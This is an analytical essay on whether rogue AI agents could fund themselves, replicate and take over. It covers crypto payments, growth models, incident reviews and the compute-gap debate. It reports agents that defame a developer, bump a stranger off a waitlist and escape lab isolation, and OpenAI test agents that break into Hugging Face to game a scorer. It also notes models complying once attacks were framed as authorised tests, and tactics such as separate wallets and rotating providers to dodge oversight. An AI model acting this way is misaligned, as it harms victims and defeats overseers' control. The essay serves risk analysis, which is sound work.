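Checks vary a lot within each row. Some smaller companies rent out servers with eight H100s and hardly ask who the customer is. Qu and colleagues list model services that accept cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents rent GPU time directly from decentralised networks of hardware owners.

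In the simplest kind of decentralised inference, each member of the network runs a whole model and charges by the token. If no member has enough memory, several can hold different layers and pass their intermediate results along. This needs little bandwidth, often only tens of kilobytes per token, but each transfer adds a delay. With eight machines and 50 milliseconds for each transfer, a token takes at least 0.4 seconds, so one user gets at most 2.5 tokens a second, compared with the 118 that Kimi K3 produced on a proper cluster.

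An agent can get past an identity check if a person is willing to pass it on the agent's behalf. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a site where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent might likewise pay someone to open an account. The police could then find and question that person.

### Why cryptocurrency matters

A bank account belongs to a person or company that the bank has identified, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet belongs, in practice, to whoever knows a secret number called its key. A program can generate a key in an instant, keep it in a file and use it to sign payments.

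Identity checks apply when somebody exchanges bank money for cryptocurrency. Banxa's *Can AI agents buy crypto* explains that the businesses handling this exchange must verify their customers' identities, and that an agent has a wallet but no identity. Banxa therefore expects agents to use accounts that people have opened. But an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on servers doesn't need to make this exchange.

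Cryptocurrency also suits very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a request that costs a tenth of a cent, the 30 cents alone is 300 times the price. Fees on some cryptocurrency networks can be less than a cent, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

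The most widely used system for machine payments is x402, which lets a program pay without needing a person's approval. Hodge (2026) describes the process in *Who's Actually Paying?*. A program requests something from a website, and the site replies with a price and the long-unused web code 402, "Payment Required". The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network's fee.

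Sellers can still turn agents away. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reported in October that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that could pay in cryptocurrency. Visa, by contrast, announced a wallet for agents in November. According to *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026), a US cardholder vouches for the agent by entering card details and a code from their bank. Visa then lists the agent's public key in a directory, where businesses can check that a request came from that agent. If most sellers came to require such a listing, a rogue agent would also need a cardholder to vouch for it.

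### Agents that have held money

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, is the best-known agent with a wallet. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion weights. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen offered it a grant, and the bot replied with a list of wants that included a better processor and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent 0.87 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000. The Daily Dot noted it was unclear whether the bot was using the wallet.

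Traders then created a cryptocurrency token, $GOAT, inspired by Truth Terminal's posts. The bot's holdings rose above $1 million, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) credits the bot's promotion of the token for the rise. But Ayrey told CIP that he chose among the model's possible outputs, so the promotion was partly his work.

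Truth Terminal's money came from a gift and a speculative craze, neither of which another agent could count on. Qu and colleagues say that most later agents with wallets also depended on a single source of income, typically issuing a token. People can make money from an AI-themed token without using an agent at all. Binns (2026) recounts in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* how scammers launched a token named after Clawd, as OpenClaw was originally called, and made millions before the price collapsed.

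Gifts could still pay for an agent's computing power. Heavy use of GLM-5.2 costs about $46 a day at the hosted price, so $50,000 would keep one agent running for about three years.

The main goal of Automaton, a 2026 project, is an agent that funds itself. Its creator, Sigil, says it needs no human operator and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy* explains that the program regularly checks its wallet, cuts back when the balance is low and stops at zero. It can buy servers from a linked marketplace, Conway Cloud, without a person opening an account or approving the purchase.

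Automaton shows that software can buy computing power, which is easier than earning the money for it. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, has a narrator who claims to be an AI agent and says it ran on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, paying for its own computing. An agent can last that long, which is under ten days, on money a person put in its wallet.

### How much money moves through machine payments

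A rogue agent could earn money by selling to other agents if they were already buying a lot from one another. Fortune reported in May 2026 that agent payments came to $73 million over a year, while Visa processes $14.5 trillion annually. The $73 million is probably an overestimate, because the records don't show whether a payer is an agent, an ordinary script or a seller paying itself.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days on Base, a blockchain associated with the exchange Coinbase. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds and found that about 85% of payments stayed within the payer's group. Because facilitators cover the fees, inflating the number of payments costs the payer almost nothing.

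Ling and colleagues could rule out 54% of the payments, by value, as circular transfers. That leaves at most $20.3 million of real trade, of which they could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. They also found that, among the 624 sellers in x402's main catalogue that had ever received a payment, the median had earned $3.96 in total.

Hodge used a looser screen on three blockchains and classified $25.6 million of $52.7 million as likely commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that seemed to come from agents. The lower figure includes only payers that varied their payments over several months and either appeared in a public registry or bought from more than one seller. This test would miss an agent that used one service repeatedly. Hodge estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402.

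Sellers also face a lot of competition. In 30 days of x402 payments that Jin and colleagues collected in August 2026, 84,314 sellers shared $639,049 from 16,892 buyers, an average of $7.58 per seller. A rival system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

### What agents earn from people

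Human customers buy far more work than agents do, so freelancing for people is a more promising source of income. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. An agent called Manus completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since that 2025 result, so it is a poor guide to what an agent could earn now.

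One agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and, according to the person who built it, made about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough for heavy use of a hosted DeepSeek V4-Pro but not GLM-5.2. However, this agent was built by a person, and the money came through a publishing platform, which might not pay an account with no identifiable owner.

Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs:

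expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Researchers lack good tests that measure together what an agent earns and what it spends on computing power. An agent may finish a $50 job and still lose money because it spent $60 on tokens.

### When a population of copies would grow

An agent that covers its costs can survive, but it needs a surplus to pay for copies. Suppose each copy earns e dollars an hour, costs h dollars an hour to run, and needs s dollars of working capital to get started. Each copy saves e − h dollars an hour. If all the savings go into new copies, the population grows at this rate:

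growth rate per hour = (e − h) ÷ s

Say a copy earns $22 an hour and costs $20, roughly the rent of seven H100s at October's prices. A new copy needs $480, or one day's rent. The population then grows by 2 ÷ 480, about 0.4%, each hour, and its doubling time is

0.693 × 480 ÷ 2 ≈ 166 hours, or about seven days

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The result is very sensitive to the margin. If earnings rise from $22 to $24, the doubling time halves. If they fall to $19, each copy uses up its $480 in 20 days.

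Without shutdowns, the population in the example grows by about 10% a day. It would shrink if hosting companies shut down more than about 10% of the copies each day and the copies' capital was lost with them. Copies on compromised machines pay no rent, so h is close to zero for them.

### What would end the growth

The formula assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first, but a market can absorb only so much of the same service. Ling and colleagues' upper limit of $20.3 million over 280 days is about $3,000 an hour, which could support about 150 copies at $20 an hour if a rogue population captured all of it. On Hodge's estimate, the agents' own spending would not support even one copy, which would cost $14,400 a month. People are a larger market, but another 2,000 blog posts on the same topics would compete with the first 2,000 for readers.

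Competition also reduces the margin on each job. If a rogue agent can do some kind of work for $20 an hour, a legitimate company can run the same open-weight model, or a better closed one, and charge little more than that. The company can also sign contracts and use a bank, while the rogue agent has the added expense of staying hidden. GPU rents can also rise, and another increase like the one in H100 contracts over the winter of 2025–26 would turn the example's 10% margin into a loss.

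Qu and colleagues reply that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at everything. It might survive on a few specialised jobs, or shut down most of its copies when business is poor. This reasonably explains how agents could survive, but a population that depends on scarce opportunities will not keep doubling.

An agent could earn more from crime than from honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue might come to commit fraud even if its maker intended something harmless. Far more money is available through crime than through x402, so agents would take longer to saturate the market. But victims complain, which would give investigators more reason to trace the agent.

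Investigators who trace an agent's wallet may be able to get the money in it frozen. Nobody can disable the wallet itself, but 99.6% of the x402 money that Hodge counted was in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency kept at a fixed value. Its issuer, Circle, keeps USDC at one dollar and can block any address from moving it. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, but its price is much less stable and fewer of the services that agents use accept it.

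A freeze would stop all the copies from paying rent if they share one wallet, but if each copy has its own, investigators would have to find the wallets one at a time. Hodge notes that machine payments are generally too small to trigger financial companies' alarms for large transfers, though there are enough of them to trigger alarms based on the number of payments.

### Training over the internet

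A group of agents with spare money might try to train a better model on scattered machines. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips share their results after every step. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, so slower connections are enough.

The company Prime Intellect did this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Sites on three continents trained it on a trillion tokens, exchanging updates only once every 100 steps. In 2025, the company made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning on an existing 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, with volunteers' machines generating the attempts at problems. But it trained the larger INTELLECT-3, also based on an existing open model, on 512 chips in a single cluster.

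Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, was trained in a much larger run over the internet that anyone with suitable hardware could join. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The table below compares the computation used to train the two from-scratch models, at six operations per weight for each token, with that of a frontier lab's model. The last row uses 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply. The largest lab runs exceed it. The costs assume rented H100s at $2.74 an hour, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second.

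| Training run | Operations | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | $114,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | $900,000 |
| Frontier model at California's threshold | 10^26 | $190 million |

Training Covenant-72B therefore took about one two-hundredth as much computing power as the frontier run in the last row. The 150 copies in the earlier example, each saving $2 an hour, would need about four months to pay for a run of Covenant-72B's size and more than 70 years to pay for the frontier run. They would do better to wait for the next good open-weight model, which they could download for free.

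## Incidents involving freely available models and agents

By late 2026, attackers had used freely available agent software to break into government systems, and agents run by private individuals had harmed strangers without being told to. The most serious loss of control on public record, however, happened at OpenAI. No agent from outside the labs appears to have kept itself running after its operator lost control of it.

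### The Taiwan intrusion

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a break-in at an unnamed Asian government. The attackers had combined two free agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation, which recorded 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents cracked 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

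Most of the methods were ordinary. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) explains that staff passwords followed a pattern based on employee numbers, so the agents could guess them. The government's single sign-on system then let 84 of the 85 accounts into other internal systems with no further check. The agents also found leftover test pages that gave a logged-in session to anyone who requested one.

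The agents made many of the tactical decisions, though. When one route failed, they searched vulnerability databases and GitHub for techniques that suited this government's software. They estimated each plan's chance of success before trying it and threw out seven apparent flaws that turned out not to exist.

#### What Dream found and what others added

The Financial Times identified the government as Taiwan's. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that hackers had attacked its agencies in July with the help of agents such as OpenClaw, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The detailed figures still come from Dream, which works for governments and gains business if they worry about such attacks.

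Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, relayed experts' belief that this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. But the ministry described a mix of manual work and agents. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, and added that a system this effective takes careful human tuning. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* described the eight agents as eight AI models. It also said they attacked a nuclear safety agency, but Dream said only that they scanned it for weaknesses.

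The link to China is also an inference. The attackers' internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. That is a clue to who wrote the reports, but it doesn't show who employed the writers. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has named a culprit.

CyberScoop calls the models open-source, but neither it nor SecureWorld names them or says who hosted them, so it is unclear whether any company could have cut off the attackers' access.

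#### Why it counts as misuse

The security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out to Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. The models at first refused to carry out some of the attack, but they complied after the operators described the work as an authorised security test. The agents were doing what their operators wanted, and there is no sign that the operators were unable to stop them. The case shows that people outside the labs have agents capable of a serious intrusion, but it does not show a loss of control.

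The intrusion also gives some idea of how long a rogue agent with the same skills might have before anyone reacted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* dates the intrusion to July 1–4. Taiwan began issuing alerts on July 20, more than two weeks later.

### A less successful hacker

Another case from the same year suggests that freely available agents still needed a lot of human help. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, traced a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who ran DeepSeek through Hermes and gave it orders over the messaging app Telegram.

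In one session in May 2026, the agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 and tried a published attack, which failed because of how their owners had configured them. The agent then decided by itself to look for a better target, compared 10 families of software, and settled on n8n, an automation tool with about 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled roughly 100 of these and found three running a vulnerable version, but attacking them required an upload form that worked without a login, and the agent could not find one.

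The hacker did better than the agent by working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 thinks the agent only narrowly failed, because it would have got in if the targets' settings had been slightly weaker. That may be true, but a rogue agent would have no human to step in when its own attempts failed.

This was misuse as well, and the hacker depended on model companies. He used DeepSeek through its developer's own service, and OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign.

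### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Both operations used software that had only recently become popular. Before OpenClaw, setting up an agent generally required writing code. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* credits OpenClaw with making agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. Many of the people who installed it in early 2026 had never secured a server.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that many users had left their agent's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that a stranger could use such a page to read every password and key the agent held. The stranger could then impersonate the owner, or send out the owner's data through the agent's usual connections so that the traffic looked normal. This would be misuse, because the owner would lose control of the agent to another person.

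Moltbook, a social network for agents, added a different weakness because agents there read text from other agents whose owners are unknown to them. This exposes them to the kind of "mind virus" that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. The Decoder describes OpenClaw and Moltbook as letting agents act across the internet with minimal human oversight. One agent that used Moltbook later attacked a stranger's reputation, and its operator suspected that the network had contributed.

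### Agents that harmed strangers

In February 2026 an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, closed the request because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side.

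At first nobody could tell whether a person had ordered the attack. The operator then came forward anonymously, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives his account. He said he had told an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun to find software projects and contribute code to them, then gave it very little guidance. He also said he had neither asked for the blog post nor read it before the agent published it.

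The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The agent could edit this file. The operator said he had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that some of the wording had changed there. He had not kept track of the edits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the agent's aggression came from him.

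Shambaugh believes the post was unplanned. The operator had an obvious reason to blame the agent, and his story is hard to check because he is anonymous. If his story is accurate, this was a mild loss of control that he allowed to continue. He could have shut the agent down when he learned of the post, but left it running for another six days. The account has since become inactive.

The operator had also rotated the agent among models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Any of the companies could have blocked the agent from using its model, but the agent would still have had the others.

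*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian case that came to light in August. A man named Andrew, who worked for an AI company, asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It then removed another customer from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do. The goal was harmless and came entirely from Andrew, but his instruction did not rule out achieving it at someone else's expense. As with Summer Yue's inbox, the problem was confined to one task.

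### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case with the most agents and the deepest intrusion began in a frontier lab. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents ran on Sol itself. The agents were working on hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

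That isolation had already failed during training in May. The agents downloaded software from an internal store called Artifactory and discovered they could leave messages for one another there. They also found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them. On July 4 their activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

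Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Some agents with little time left on their own exercises ran experiments that were likely to make them fail those exercises, because the results would help the other agents.

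The agents were trying to pass a test, and many were working on exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that produced the right answer to any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

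On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that people had exposed on the internet. A day later agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines.

#### How it ended

The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI knew about it. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents had reached the end of their scheduled runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little in the intrusion that helped with the scorer. From July 13, agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

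Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached any OpenAI data. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of login credentials led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. On July 20, it found that its own agents were connected to the attack, and it later locked away the research model's weights.

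Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could stop the agents because they were all running on its computers. It had also launched all of them and was paying for the hardware. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying its weights to another machine or buying computing power, so the incident shows a serious lapse of control but neither of the next two links. The agents came closest to survival through the message board, which let new agents continue the work of those that had stopped. An agent on a private server would have a scheduled end only if its operator had set one.

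### How far to trust the record

Sorting the incidents by whether the agent did what its operator wanted, and whether the operator could stop it, gives this picture:

| Incident | Who set the goal | Model | As the operator wanted? | Could the operator stop it? | What it demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan intrusion | Unidentified attackers | Not named | Yes | Apparently | Capable agents outside the labs |
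| Zhuhai hacker | The hacker | DeepSeek | Yes, but its attacks failed | Yes | The same, at a lower level of skill |
| Matplotlib post | An anonymous operator | Several in rotation | No, by his account | Yes, but he waited | A mild lapse of control |
| Gym booking | The agent's owner | Claude | Only in part | Presumably | A mild lapse of control |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Once it had noticed | A serious lapse, inside a lab |

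Agents outside the labs have shown serious hacking ability and have escaped their operators' control, but no single incident has involved both. Self-replication has so far occurred only in laboratory tests. The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining is the closest any of these agents has come to raising its own money.

The comparison between labs and private users is less reliable than the table suggests, because incidents outside labs are much less likely to become public. Suppose half of incidents at labs become public, but only one in twenty elsewhere. Three public cases of each would then represent six incidents at labs and 60 elsewhere. These rates are invented, but the ways in which the private cases came to light suggest that many others have not. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 discovered the Zhuhai operation only because the agent, asked to share some files, put the hacker's entire home directory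 online. Dream also relied on files from the attackers' side. The Matplotlib agent's victim happened to write about the incident publicly. A hobbyist whose agent damages something may never find out, or may choose to keep quiet about it.

Labs keep far better records. OpenAI could give outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. However, keeping records does not guarantee that anyone reads them. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not grasp what that meant. Labs also have reasons to stay silent. OpenAI has disclosed a great deal, but only after the victim went public.

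In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The same article cites a survey by the security company Salt Security, in which nearly half of the professionals questioned had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Suspicion is weak evidence, and Salt Security has an interest in the result, but few of those events can have reached the news.

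Under-reporting hides small incidents much more easily than large ones. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, and a private group's agents would presumably have set off the same alarms. A population of rogue agents breaking into companies on that scale for months would leave many victims, so it is unlikely that one exists unnoticed. But a single agent that rented a cheap server and bothered no one could easily have escaped attention.

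## What separates a surviving rogue agent from a takeover

A rogue agent survives as long as one copy of it keeps running somewhere. The Emotet malware network survived a police operation in eight countries, but it never came close to taking power. To take over, rogue agents would have to overpower human institutions while companies and governments used AI against them, often better AI than the agents had.

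### What survival leaves out

Keeping one server running takes little work, but a takeover would take a great deal and so would need many agents. A cluster of 32 rented H100s can run about two Kimi K3 agents at a time. A fleet of 10,000 could therefore run about 600, half as many as OpenAI had working when its agents broke into Hugging Face. At October's rental price, the fleet would cost about $240 million a year. The same chips could run at least 10,000 agents on a model with 27 billion weights, but each agent would be much less capable.

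The agents would also have to work together. Copies of one model start with the same tendencies, but each copy sees only its own machine, messages and notes. OpenAI's agents got round this with a message board, but OpenAI wiped the board just by repairing the software it was on. Agents scattered across many hosting companies could message each other often, but investigators could then follow those messages from one copy to the next. Copies that communicated less would be harder to eradicate but could do less together.

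An agent trying to take power would probably have to keep a plan working for months. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of four runs. Newer models may well do better, but the test suggests a lasting difficulty. Agents do best when they can make many small attempts and quickly see which worked. An agent planning a takeover would get few such chances, because one failed attempt could alert the defenders.

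Even a rogue agent that succeeded completely online would leave people in charge of power stations, chip factories and armies. In May 2024 Segerie published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, which warned that escaped agents could become impossible to remove. One commenter replied that a disaster for the internet was more likely, perhaps as bad as a major solar flare, and that overall loss of control would also require widespread robotics. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares four fictional accounts of escaped AIs, and the two with the most complete takeovers both assume advanced robots. In one of those two, the AI also recruits criminal groups and cults to rebuild industry for it.

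### The compute gap

Agents that lacked these skills could try to gain them through their own AI research, but they would be competing with labs that have far more chips. Suppose a rogue fleet has 10,000 chips and a lab has a million, so the fleet has 1% of the lab's computing power. Suppose also that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute:

fleet's pace ÷ lab's pace = (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000)^0.5 = 0.01^0.5 = 0.1

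If pace scales with compute to the power of 0.5, a fleet with 1% of the lab's compute moves at a tenth of the lab's pace. The exponent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Compute would make no difference if the exponent were 0, and the same fleet would move at 1% of the lab's pace if it were 1.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* simulates a company that loses nine-tenths of its research compute, with equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Takeoff, the period when AI does most AI research and speeds it up, then takes about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This implies that the slowdown equals the factor by which compute is cut, raised to the power of about 0.78. If that exponent stays the same, a hundredfold cut would make takeoff take about 36 times as long (6 × 6).

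| Exponent | Basis | Pace of a fleet with 1% of the compute | Time to match one month of the lab's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Made up, to show a case that favours the fleet | About 1/3 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | The square-root assumption | 1/10 | 10 months |
| 0.54 | Low end of the simulation's range | About 1/12 | 1 year |
| 0.78 | The simulation's median | 1/36 | 3 years |
| 0.90 | High end of the range | 1/64 | Just over 5 years |
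| 1 | Pace proportional to compute | 1/100 | Just over 8 years |

The exponent is probably above 0.5 for a rogue fleet, because the fleet's researchers run on the same chips as its experiments. Losing chips would reduce both, whereas a human team that lost most of its chips would still have its researchers.

A lab with a million chips is a realistic comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training. The fleet's 10,000 chips would have equaled about 1.1% of that half. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026. If its research compute also tripled, a fleet that stayed the same size would have dropped to about 0.4%. On the square-root assumption, the fleet's pace would have fallen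 from a ninth of OpenAI's to a sixteenth.

#### Whether clever researchers could make up for missing chips

A fleet might do better than these figures if good ideas could replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour substitutes for compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, each could largely replace the other. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieved almost nothing without extra compute.

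Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case between those extremes. With compute K and research labour L both set to 1 for a lab today, and equal weight on each, the formula is:

pace = (½ × K^−0.2 + ½ × L^−0.2)^−5

As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the pace approaches 2^5 × K, which for the lab is 32 times its present pace. A fleet with 1% of the lab's compute has a K of 0.01, so its pace would stay below 0.32 times the lab's present pace, however many researchers it had and however clever they were. The −0.2 is one of several plausible values, so this limit is at least as uncertain as the exponents in the table.

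A small fleet may also struggle to improve itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some improvements in training methods help only at large scale, so a small fleet would gain little from them even if it knew about them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, experiments, running the AI researchers and training as separate possible bottlenecks. A rogue fleet would have to divide its chips among the last three and reserve some to earn money for rent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) attributes the rapid increase in the length of tasks agents can complete to growth in compute, and projects substantial delays if compute growth slows. If that is right, a fleet that could not add chips would have trouble training itself to carry out long plans.

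Most of the fleet's improvement would therefore come from other people's work. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general measure. In four months, a fleet moving at a tenth of a lab's pace would make 12 days' worth of the lab's progress. The fleet would gain far more by downloading the next good open-weight model, but everyone else could download that model too.

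### The debate over replication and adaptation

Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is the ability of an AI to copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to whatever people do to stop it. Segerie argues that an agent with full ARA would be past the point of no return. People would already be sharing the model's file, so anyone could start it again after a purge. Copies could also lie dormant on home computers, which would be unaffected if every large cloud company restarted its machines. Shutting down the internet to stop the agent would eventually starve the cities. A single surviving copy could spread again, and natural selection would favour copies that were better at protecting themselves and gaining resources.

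Segerie estimated a 60% chance that this would lead to an irreversible, gradual loss of control. He expected the earliest versions to be "very dumb" and perhaps stoppable, and was more worried about the next generation.

The main sceptical reply to Segerie's post was that rogue agents would have to improve as fast as the labs with far less compute, while living on the fringes of society and constantly evading shutdown. Superintelligent agents could do this, in the commenter's view, but agents of roughly human ability probably could not. The commenter was much more worried about the millions of other AIs that people would meanwhile be giving sensitive work, including AI research. On this view, an agent needs only the skill of a decent software engineer to replicate, but serious danger starts with expert or superhuman skill, for example in hacking.

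Palisade's experiments, two years later, support the sceptics' view that self-copying doesn't require a very capable model. A fairly small model copied itself, though only between machines with planted security flaws. For the strongest models, the closest evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded in May that agents inside leading labs could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

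Another reply to Segerie was that agents good at hacking could steal more compute than the labs have. Enough chips exist for this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The five labs in Epoch's other survey were using about 6 million of them, which fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that most of the supply goes elsewhere. But five American companies own over 70% of the total. A fleet of a million chips would be 5% of the world's supply, and the agents could hardly assemble it without taking many from companies that watch their machines closely and bill customers for every hour.

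Some people who accept the sceptics' argument still worry about the labs slowing down. If the labs stopped all research because their models had become too dangerous, and nobody released new open-weight models, a fleet moving at a tenth of the labs' old pace would close a four-month gap in 40 months. It would need 12 years at the simulation's median exponent. A pause of a year or two would therefore be fairly safe from a fleet of this size, but a much longer one would also require people to find and shut down the fleet.

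The two sides' main points are compatible, since a population of agents could be almost impossible to eradicate and still be too small and weak to overpower anyone. The sides disagree about whether the population would stay that small and weak, which depends on whether the agents could find a way around the compute gap.

### Attacks that are easier than defence

A weaker agent might win by attacking somewhere very hard to defend. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that an attacker who wins in a single field sufficient for takeover has beaten the whole defence, however strong the rest of it is. Defenders also have to obey the law, while a rogue agent can break into servers and spend stolen money. But defenders have budgets, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities.

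In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that stronger, well-behaved AIs would be enough to stop out-of-control ones. People might not trust the defending AIs with the necessary powers, those AIs might lack resources, and destroying things may be easier than protecting them. If Byrnes is right, open models would still matter even if the defenders were superintelligent.

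Biology is the usual example of a field that favours attackers. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt 1)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", but adds that ready access to vaccines and treatments would make it much harder to cause a pandemic. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues that new technology seldom shifts the balance between attackers and defenders for long. For example, viruses and ransomware have never endangered a large part of the internet.

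A commenter there objected that the balance did shift in the defenders' favour when cryptographers invented public-key encryption in the 1970s. Without it, far less of the economy would be online, and the internet would look just as safe because people would have kept their valuables off it. The internet's apparent safety is therefore partly a result of people not exposing what they cannot protect. People cannot avoid exposure to a disease as easily as they can keep a bank's records offline.

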